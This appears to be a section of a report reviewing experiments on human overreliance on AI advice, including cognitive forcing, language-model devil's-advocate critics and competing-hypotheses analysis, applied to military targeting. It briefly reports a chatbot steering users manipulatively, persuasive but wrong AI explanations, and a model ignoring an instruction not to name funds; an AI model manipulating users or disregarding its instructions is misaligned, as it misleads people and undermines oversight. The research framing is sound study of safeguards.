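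| Right ingredient and replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time without its advice, but only 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Forcing raised that to 27%, recovering 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to the bad advice. The share of people who made a mistake of their own hardly changed, so most of those who stopped agreeing with the AI found the right ingredient.

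The gain was less clear for the whole decision, which included the replacement. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 9%. Full agreement with the AI fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The averages suggest that its gain on questions the AI got wrong was offset by a loss on questions the AI got right. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, people who saw the explanation at once must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of the questions the AI got right, compared with about 67% for people in the forcing designs. This is rough arithmetic on statistically adjusted averages, but it fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of the experiment, in which forcing reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions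 as well as its incorrect ones.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and a 30-second wait appeared to work about as well as recording a judgment. But on average fewer than 50 people used each interface, and each person saw only three wrong suggestions with it, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It is better evidence for holding advice back than for asking for a judgment.

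### Who gained from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into halves by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped the high half. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of participants' answers that were correct on the whole decision from 2% to 11% in the high half and from 3% to 6% in the low half, and only the first rise was statistically significant. The gains were much closer for the choice of ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half.

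A significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other is weak evidence that the halves differ. But a later experiment found a similar pattern in a larger sample, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. In that experiment, researchers at Beijing Normal University studied how sceptical people are of ChatGPT's answers, which can include fluent falsehoods.

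The split also shows a problem with measuring overreliance only by how often people agree with wrong recommendations. When explanations appeared immediately, people high in need for cognition picked the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in it. The low group was no better at spotting the AI's errors. They more often chose a different wrong ingredient (38% of the time, compared with 16%), so fewer of their answers could match the AI's. An armed force using this measure could mistake its weaker analysts for its more independent ones.

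Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective designs for the small fraction of cases in which they would substantially improve the decision. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explores fitting the support to the case and to the person's traits, including need for cognition. This is difficult in targeting because someone has to predict which cases would benefit. A model trained on past errors would be based only on the errors that somebody had discovered.

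### Giving only part of the reasons

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested the fourth variant. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected the spelling and grammar of short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none.

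Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that a gap in the reasons is not helpful in itself. The result fits the idea that people check advice when checking takes little effort. With a full explanation, they can add up the length of a whole route or reread a sentence with every correction shown. A partial explanation makes these checks harder.

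The result might reverse if the advice came with a persuasive explanation that is hard to check, such as an account of why a man's phone calls resemble a courier's. Withholding half of that explanation might leave some healthy doubt. Neither experiment tested advice of this kind.

The interface could also show a question instead of the conclusion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which an AI framed its explanations as questions. People judged the logic of statements more accurately with the questions than with ordinary causal explanations or no feedback. A system that showed the question "What else could produce this pattern of calls?" would use the same technique.

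### Plans, drafts and the user's own reasoning

Chatbots give intelligence analysts longer answers than a short recommendation such as "remove the rice". Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied forcing functions for one kind of longer answer, the plan of steps that many AI tools now write before carrying out a request. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews, and an AI that produced both a plan and a draft.

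Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second group considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing reported mental load. Combining the two exercises had no clear advantage and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so an armed force that asked its analysts which design they preferred might choose the less effective one.

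The three forcing designs in the meal experiment changed when people saw the advice but gave no instructions on how to think about it. Ghosh and colleagues present their work as an extension of that experiment, but they inaccurately describe it as having required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The two experiments therefore support different measures. The questions about assumptions came after the AI had written its plan, so they could not have prevented people from anchoring on it, though they may have helped people move away from it.

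In the case of the Chinese ship, such questions might have drawn attention to the assumptions behind the chatbot's answer, such as that the manifest described the actual cargo, or that equipment with several uses was meant for a weapons programme. An analyst can ask those questions without first doing the whole analysis by hand. A strict judgment-first design would have required the analyst to read the underlying reports and reach a view, which is the work people use a chatbot to avoid.

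In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative to giving people a recommendation. Twenty-one people, most with investing experience, managed a simulated portfolio of funds. At one stage, a language model recommended what to buy and sell. At another, participants wrote down what they intended to do and why, and the model inserted comments on gaps in their reasoning, such as overlapping funds.

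| | AI recommends | AI comments on the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the stage | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Trades that reflect the AI's influence | 45% matched a recommendation | 23% were not in the user's original plan |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the returns | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

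People who wrote first looked at more of the evidence and kept more of their own plan. The 45% and 23% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first includes trades that people would have made without any recommendation. The lower confidence may be a good sign, given how much the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments raised people's confidence whether its answers were right or wrong.

The experiment had 21 participants and no tests of statistical significance, so its results are preliminary and need follow-up. A portfolio has no single right answer, so Reicherts and colleagues could not measure overreliance and instead measured how well participants spread their risk. Participants spread it slightly better across countries when the AI commented on their reasoning, and slightly better across industries when it made recommendations.

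The researchers instructed the model not to name specific funds in its comments, but during the pilot it occasionally did. In a targeting system, the same lapse would give the analyst a recommendation, which the format is meant to avoid.

### Radiologists and psychiatric emergencies

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to help identify findings in X-ray images. The radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start in one workflow, and only after recording a provisional decision in the other.

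Radiologists who recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated the advice as less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. They took no longer overall, despite the extra step. The result is good evidence that the order affects how far experts move towards a machine's answer, but deciding first did not make the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad.

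Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. The AI recommendations were biased, and none of the interventions reduced the bias that these recommendations introduced into people's decisions. The failure was most marked among participants low in need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

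One plausible reason is that thinking longer about a case helps only if the case contains something that reveals the error. In the meal task, people could see the rice on the plate. Nothing in a short description of a distressed stranger shows whether he will become violent, so a person who pauses to think may find no reason to disagree with the recommendation. Many targeting decisions are more like judging the stranger than judging the meal. An analyst can count the wheels on a truck from above but can't see whether the driver belongs to an armed group.

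In an earlier experiment on similar emergencies, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between calling for medical help and calling the police. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Replacing the recommendation with a descriptive flag did prevent this bias, and people kept to their original decisions.

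The two experiments may differ in other ways that matter, so they do not prove that descriptions are safer than forcing a judgment first. They do suggest that the content of a system's output can matter as much as its timing. For example, "Vehicle has stood beside a launch site since Tuesday" leaves an analyst more to decide than "probable launcher, recommend strike".

### Stubbornness, token answers and extra effort

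A person who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendation more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their own judgment. Time pressure may make this worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in emergency medicine, discusses two earlier experiments in which hurried people tended to keep the AI's advice if they saw it first, and their own decision if the advice came later.

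If so, a judgment-first design in dynamic targeting would make analysts anchor on their own first judgment instead of the machine's recommendation, which may be better. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites an experiment that compared showing advice before and after people made their own judgment, with and without time pressure. Its results suggest that hurried people may balance speed and accuracy better when they see the advice first.

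The meal experiment suggests that giving in to the AI is at least as common as stubbornness. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people using the forcing designs ended up with it 27% of the time. If those who answered first were typical of the people using the forcing designs, many of them must have had the right answer and given it up after seeing the AI's recommendation.

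Designers can also avoid leaving the decision to a stubborn analyst. When the analyst's recorded answer differs from the system's, the software could send the case to a second analyst who has seen neither answer. In the launcher example, 26 of 100 cases would go to a second analyst. One reason to make the referral automatic is that the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study became less willing to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

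Token answers are a more practical worry. Software can't make anyone form a judgment, and a tired analyst may enter whatever brings up the recommendation soonest. Buçinca and colleagues had this problem in their own sample. They excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for choosing an ingredient that was not on the plate in more than 55% of the questions, but an armed force can't leave its inattentive analysts out of the results. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 review of language models' roles in decisions, notes that forcing functions may in some cases worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors.

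A record of first judgments helps a supervisor check whether an analyst is really examining each case. The supervisor can compare the analyst's first answers with the truth in cases where it is known, including test cases planted for the purpose. Answers no better than guesses would suggest that the analyst is not really looking. A long series of clicks on "accept" can't show this, because it looks the same from a careful reviewer as from a careless one. The first answers have to be compared with the truth rather than with the system's recommendations. If the system labels nine objects in ten "launcher", an analyst who always enters "launcher" will nearly always agree with it and rarely have to explain a disagreement.

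Requiring written reasons means that even a token answer takes more work. Reicherts and colleagues' software required at least two funds and a reason for each, and participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes writing. They did this only once, on a video call with a researcher, for a 30-euro voucher. An analyst on the fortieth target of a shift might not write as carefully.

The last objection is that people may have caught more of the AI's mistakes only because the designs made them try harder, in which case any demand for effort would have worked as well. The meal experiment can't rule this out. A 30-second wait did about as well as a recorded judgment, and people tended to handle the AI's errors best with the interfaces they found most difficult. To separate the effect of effort from the effect of seeing the recommendation later, an experiment would need a group that saw it immediately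 and then had to study it for 30 seconds. None of the six interfaces in the main analysis worked that way.

Vasconcelos and colleagues would accept part of the objection, since they treat forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. Someone who has already worked out an answer has done most of the checking and needs only seconds to compare it with the AI's. On that view, the design works through effort, but effort alone does not explain the results. If people had simply tried harder, they should also have done better when the AI was right, and in the meal experiment they seem to have done slightly worse.

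More demanding designs have not reliably done better, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warned some participants whenever the chatbot tried to manipulate them. The warnings cut the share of its steered recommendations that participants followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Participants who received the same warnings and also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the share with no warnings or with warnings alone.

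Teaching people to think harder also has a mixed record. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists, cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) titled *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. Buçinca and colleagues reviewed other medical research and report that steps added at the time of a decision work better than training beforehand.

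What people think about may matter more than how hard they think. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the group that did two exercises gained less than the group that only examined assumptions. The questions that worked best directed people to weaknesses in the AI's reasoning, which a blank box for a first impression does not do.

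## Generating counter-arguments to the recommendation

A devil's-advocate design generates some of the objections that analysts would otherwise have to think of themselves. Decades of research on human devil's advocates suggest that they are better than no critic but worse than someone who really disagrees. Only a few experiments have tested language models in this role. When Chiang and colleagues used one to challenge an AI's advice, groups became slightly more accurate but did not follow wrong advice significantly less often.

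### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Armed forces have assigned people to produce counter-arguments, in red teams and in Israel's intelligence review unit, so it matters in practice whether assigned critics improve judgment. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. That comparison doesn't show whether critics have to believe what they say.

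Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by keeping the arguments the same and changing only who seemed to be making them. She describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with other people, who followed a script. On the first ballot, two of them sided with the participant in favour of a low award, and a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some dissenters seemed to hold that view, while others argued it because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating the participant's own ideas from paraphrases of other people's.

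Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt thoughts that supported the participant's initial position, even though an authentic dissenter made identical arguments. Their follow-up measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. It included three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. Authentic dissent produced better results than all three. Sincerity alone can't explain this, because one of the advocates was known to believe the assigned argument. Assigning someone the role seems to weaken their argument even when they believe it.

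In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but that nobody can argue properly with someone who is pretending to disagree. Her experiments measured thoughts and solutions, but did not test whether people stopped accepting wrong advice.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) also found that real disagreement among group members was better than a devil's advocate at countering the group's tendency to look for information that supports the choice it already favours. An important reason was that disagreement made the group less confident. A group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look for evidence against it.

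In the 2006 study *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose the best of four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. A dissenter who is wrong can therefore still help, by making the group share what its members know.

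Authentic and assigned dissent may also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. They were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when members disagreed at the outset and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may help most when someone on the team already has doubts, but overreliance is more worrying when nobody does.

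### A language model that argues against an AI

People who play devil's advocate may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold, and may worry about how the group will treat them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, hoped that a language model would avoid both problems. A model has no standing in the group to protect. But a model told to object is still an assigned critic, so Nemeth's findings give some reason to doubt that it would work better.

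The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read short profiles of eight criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first recorded their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The AI was a small statistical model, separate from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI language model used as the critic.

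The critic challenged either the AI's prediction or the view that most members had started with. In some groups it raised three short objections at the start of the discussion and made no further comments. In others it took part throughout, replying with a question or comment when somebody argued for the position it was challenging. Another 24 groups had no critic.

Only the critic that attacked the AI's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 6 to 7 percentage points, which is about half a case out of eight. The evidence for this gain is weak (*p* = 0.047). If the tests were independent, four critics with no effect would still produce at least one result this strong about one time in six.

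No critic significantly changed how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. Since each case had only two possible answers, the accuracy gain must have come from groups following wrong advice less often, right advice more often, or both, but the experiment was too small to show which.

The critic also helped least with the cases where the AI was least accurate. Chiang and colleagues had left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the AI's training data, and the AI was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the test, compared with 62.5% of the others. Most of the accuracy gain came from the others. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a critic with information about the gap in the training data might have done better, because theirs had nothing to indicate that these cases were unusual for the AI.

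Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for targeting. The AI was wrong in about 44% of the test cases, far more than an armed force would tolerate, so the groups had much more to gain from doubting it than military operators would. All 120 groups also used a judgment-first design, since everyone made a prediction before seeing the AI's. The result is therefore an estimate of what a critic adds to that design, and doesn't show how well a critic works without it.

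Groups with the most effective critic liked their discussions least. They rated their own performance at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups whose critic attacked the AI only at the start. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without a critic. As in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

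In the chat logs, one critic corrected a factual error by pointing out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile. But some critics repeated themselves until people ignored them ("Let the devil dance by its own," one participant wrote), and some kept asking about facts that the profile did not contain.

Critics that argued against the majority's view did not significantly affect accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the critics' arguments were not good enough to change a settled opinion, or that the criticism made people less confident and less willing to talk. In a targeting cell, this would favour a critic that challenges the software's recommendation over one that challenges the team's opinion, though the direct comparison between the two kinds of critic was not quite significant.

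### Unequal rank and scattered information

A targeting cell also has ranks. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group chose a team leader and a contractor, and background instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one.

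Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counter-argument to the majority after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send GPT-4o a private message, which GPT-4o reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors did not know the junior could do this. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

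| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counter-arguments | AI also relays the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI generated its own counter-arguments, but felt less safe and more marginalised when it relayed their dissent. Some seniors said they ignored the AI's messages because they thought no person was behind them. When a message relayed a junior's dissent, that junior then watched the group dismiss it. This is consistent with Nemeth's work, since hiding the author made authentic dissent look like an assigned role. The estimates are rough because each AI condition had only 12 juniors.

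Neither design changed the decisions much, and they matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The choices had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether giving the junior more influence would have improved them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same 12 groups that received only counter-arguments, so its results are not independent confirmation. It does report that seniors also became more satisfied with the outcome, rating it 6.19 out of 7 with the AI and 5.72 without.

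The clearest improvement in decisions comes from an experiment in which the critic was one part of a larger system. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member held some information that the others lacked, just as one intelligence analyst may have imagery and another intercepted calls. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

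All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the model (32.6%) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5%). The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. People found the shared version easier to work with, and neither version made the task feel significantly more demanding.

Nobody knows how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nearly all the groups with the model also received summaries and many received prompts. The measure also required a unanimous vote, which groups with the model were more likely to reach. Part of the gain may therefore have come from members who already knew the right answer persuading the last holdout. The experiment included no AI recommendation, so it is evidence about pooling information rather than about overreliance.

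### Arguments for and against

A critic responds to a recommendation that people have already seen. An alternative is to show the case for and against it together, so that neither comes first. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024) by asking 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true.

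When a language model explained why a claim was true or false, people checked the claim faster than with search results and about as accurately overall. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Showing them one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this overreliance. It also made them less accurate where the one-sided explanation had been right, and they did not do significantly better than people with search results.

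Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, describe a similar danger in an experiment on loan approvals. The 306 participants could question an AI system's predictions through a fixed display, a simple rule-based assistant or a language model. The language model's natural, persuasive answers led people to trust the system even when its predictions were wrong.

A counter-argument can expose a persuasive falsehood if readers have a way to tell good arguments from bad. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a story, one right and one wrong. The human judges could not read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who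 had neither the story nor a debate.

In intelligence work, there may be no complete text to quote from. If one paragraph argues that a man's phone calls resemble a courier's and an equally polished one argues that he is a plumber, the reader may conclude that the odds are even, which would be a serious mistake when the system is right 95% of the time.

### How much an objection tells the reader

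If a critic objects to every recommendation, only the content of its argument can help, because it would have objected whether or not the recommendation was sound. If it objects only to some recommendations, the objection itself can also be a warning.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. Its critic generates objections to 70% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones. That makes 35 justified objections and 285 unjustified ones, so only about 11% of the 320 objections are justified. Of the 680 recommendations without an objection, 15 (about 2%) are wrong.

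| Critic | Objections that point to a real error | Errors among recommendations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 5% | None pass |
| Objects to 70% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice | 11% | 2.2% |
| Objects to 70% of wrong advice and 4% of right advice | 48% | 1.6% |

Wrong advice is rare, so most of the objections are false alarms, as were most of the sceptical reviewer's refusals in the first section. Reducing these false alarms is the most effective way for a designer to make an objection more trustworthy.

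A reviewer who refused every recommendation that drew an objection would refuse 285 good ones to stop 35 bad ones. Correct decisions would fall from 950 to 700. By the reasoning in the first section, this policy is worthwhile only if wrongly accepting a recommendation is more than about eight times as bad as wrongly refusing one.

The same critic is much more useful for deciding what to check. Checking the 320 recommendations that drew objections would cover 35 of the 50 errors, while checking 320 at random would cover about 16. For the reviewer in the second section, whose checks catch half of all errors, an objection raises the effort worth spending on a check from a fortieth of the potential loss to about an eighteenth. When the critic raises no objection, that figure falls to about a ninetieth, so the reviewer will check those cases less. This is sensible as long as the reviewer correctly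 judges how likely an error is when the critic doesn't object.

If a critic objects to every recommendation, its objection doesn't change the 5% chance of an error, but a good argument can still make a check easier or more likely to succeed. In the case of the Chinese ship, the objection "intelligence can be incomplete" would have applied to any report and given the analyst nothing to check. "The manifest names a component with civilian uses, so who is the buyer?" would have given the analyst a reason to identify the buyer. A rough test of an objection is whether it would apply just as well to a correct recommendation. By that test, the critics in Chiang and colleagues' experiment wasted people's time when they pointed out facts that were missing from every profile.

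Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, suggest basing the critic's arguments on specific facts about the case. Their paper, which the US military's combatant commands helped to fund, proposes prompts that make a language model critique an AI system's explanation of its own output. The critique might be that two methods of explaining the output identify different features as the most important, or that a 10% change in one input would reverse the decision. The researchers have not tested whether the prompts help people catch errors.

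### Critics that make the same mistakes

The 70% in the example depends on the critic recognising most of the recommender's errors, which it may not do if the same language model does both jobs. A model that has learned to associate a certain type of truck with rocket launchers will probably make the same association when it reviews the recommendation. An instruction to object changes what the model writes but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so it may produce an objection but miss the one that matters.

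Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from such a shared blind spot. The critic objects to only 30% of those, the same rate as for good advice, but still objects to 70% of the other 20. It now catches 23 errors instead of 35, and only about 7% of its objections are to wrong recommendations. Among the recommendations that draw no objection, 3.9% are wrong, not much below the original 5%. A reviewer who believed the earlier figure of 2.2% would check these too little.

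*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls arguments between closely related models "pseudo-debates" and recommends using models that differ deeply from one another, but it presents no measurements of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared error across more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. A critic model from another supplier may therefore still make the same errors as the model it is meant to challenge.

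Different models can also make the same mistake because they have the same evidence. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, a language model criticised a different type of AI, but both worked from the same eight facts about each defendant. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a critic that reads the same database will find nothing wrong with the recommendation to strike it. To catch that error, the critic would need evidence the recommender did not have, such as recent imagery or a report from someone who has seen the building. A second report would not help if it came from the same mistaken informant as the first.

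The critic's reasoning should also be independent. A model that receives the recommendation first may anchor on it, as a person can. A designer could apply judgment-first design to the critic by having it assess the evidence before it receives the recommendation, and object only if its assessment differs. This would be closer to authentic dissent, because the objection would come from a different reading of the evidence rather than an instruction to disagree. None of the experiments with language-model critics described here worked this way.

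A force can test a critic's independence, as it can test an analyst's attention, by planting recommendations it knows to be right or wrong and counting how often the critic objects to each kind. If the critic objects to both at the same rate, an objection is no sign that a recommendation is wrong, however well written the objection is. The planted errors need to resemble the recommender's own, because a critic that spots crude invented mistakes may still miss the kind the system makes.

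### Refused advice and false reassurance

A fluent counter-argument could lead people to reject correct advice. Chiang and colleagues tested for this effect and did not find it. Groups whose critic challenged the AI at the start followed correct advice slightly more often than groups without a critic, though the difference could be chance (*p* = 0.062). But the critic, GPT-3.5, argued weakly by current standards, and a better model could argue more convincingly against good recommendations as well as bad ones. Si and colleagues found that people were less accurate when they saw both sides, which suggests that the danger is real. No published experiment has measured it with military analysts.

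The opposite danger is that people hear an objection, dismiss it, and become more confident. Nemeth's first experiment partly supports this worry, because the devil's advocate led people to think of reasons they had been right. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the AI's counter-arguments left people more satisfied with decisions that had hardly changed. But satisfaction isn't confidence, and in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the critic that argued throughout made people think less of their own performance.

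People can reasonably become more confident in a recommendation if a critic that catches most errors finds only weak objections after a thorough check, because the recommendation is then more likely to be right. They would be mistaken to become just as confident when the critic produces stock objections to everything. An experimenter could test whether people make this mistake by showing them the same wrong recommendations with a strong objection, a stock objection or no objection, and then asking how sure they are. The experiments on language-model critics have not included that comparison.

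Any false reassurance could spread beyond the person who read the objection. If the analyst in the ship case had asked an AI critic to challenge the finding and then dismissed its objections, he or she might still have written in the report that the finding had passed an adversarial review. The officers planning the boarding would then have had another reason to trust the report, without being able to tell how good the review had been.

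## Showing alternative hypotheses and missing evidence

An evidence display lays out the facts behind a recommendation instead of arguing against it. Intelligence agencies have taught a pen-and-paper version for years, but in a randomised trial with 50 analysts it did not improve accuracy. The case for marking missing evidence is stronger, though it rests more on probability theory than on experiments.

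If software identifies a building as a barracks, a display could sort the evidence by hypothesis to show the analyst which facts suggest a barracks, which suggest a school, and which fit both. It could show questions such as "What would you expect to see here if this were a school?" Or it could flag weaknesses in the evidence: the newest image is two years old, all three reports come from one informant, or nobody has looked for military vehicles.

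Sorting helps analysts who have the facts but have considered only one explanation, and questions help those who have not thought about the reasons for their decision. Neither helps much when an analyst's file lacks the image needed to decide, so a targeting display probably also needs flags for missing evidence.

### How analysis of competing hypotheses works

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports the explanation they already prefer, and to give it too much weight. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter it, and the method has its own chapter in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had analysts follow eight steps:

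1. List all the hypotheses. Only one of them can be true and, ideally, they cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
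6. Work out whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine it.

The fifth step is the most controversial because it leaves out all evidence for a hypothesis. The matrix below applies a scoring example from Mandel and colleagues' paper to an imaginary building.

| Evidence | Barracks | Warehouse |
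|---|---|---|
| Men in uniform go in every day | 2 | 0 |
| There is a guard post at the gate | 2 | 0 |
| Lorries deliver supplies | 2 | 1 |
| Military radio signals come from the site | 2 | 0 |
| No vehicles stay overnight | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

ACH favours the warehouse, although four of the five facts strongly suggest a barracks. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but a building can be a barracks and still have no vehicles one night. Some wariness of supporting evidence is still sensible, because a false hypothesis can fit a lot of it.

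ACH also leaves "consistent" undefined. One analyst could take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. A barracks very likely has guards at the gate, but guards don't by themselves make a building very likely to be a barracks, because banks and ministries have them too. The two analysts could therefore give different ratings and never find out why.

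### What happened when analysts used it

A 2009 US government manual described analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence, as Mandel and colleagues point out. They tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had half a day's training in ACH and then had to use it. The others had no ACH training and could work however they liked.

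The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes, two hostile and two friendly, a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written working, so the two papers report the same trial.

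| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Tested whether the conclusion depended on an assumption | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation between ratings of how useful each fact was and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

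The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance, but those in the last three are statistically significant. ACH helped analysts recognise useful evidence and prompted them to question their assumptions, but their answers were no better. Neither group did well, since random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points.

One likely reason is that ACH has no step for base rates, or how common each possibility is before considering the evidence. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Given all the information, the man most likely came from the Conda, a hostile tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%. An analyst who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would choose the Acanda, at 36%, although they make up only 5% of the population. That analyst would also put the probability that the man came from one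 of the two hostile tribes at 69% rather than 54%. For a building, the base rate is the share of similar buildings in the district that are military, and a display could show it at the top of the screen.

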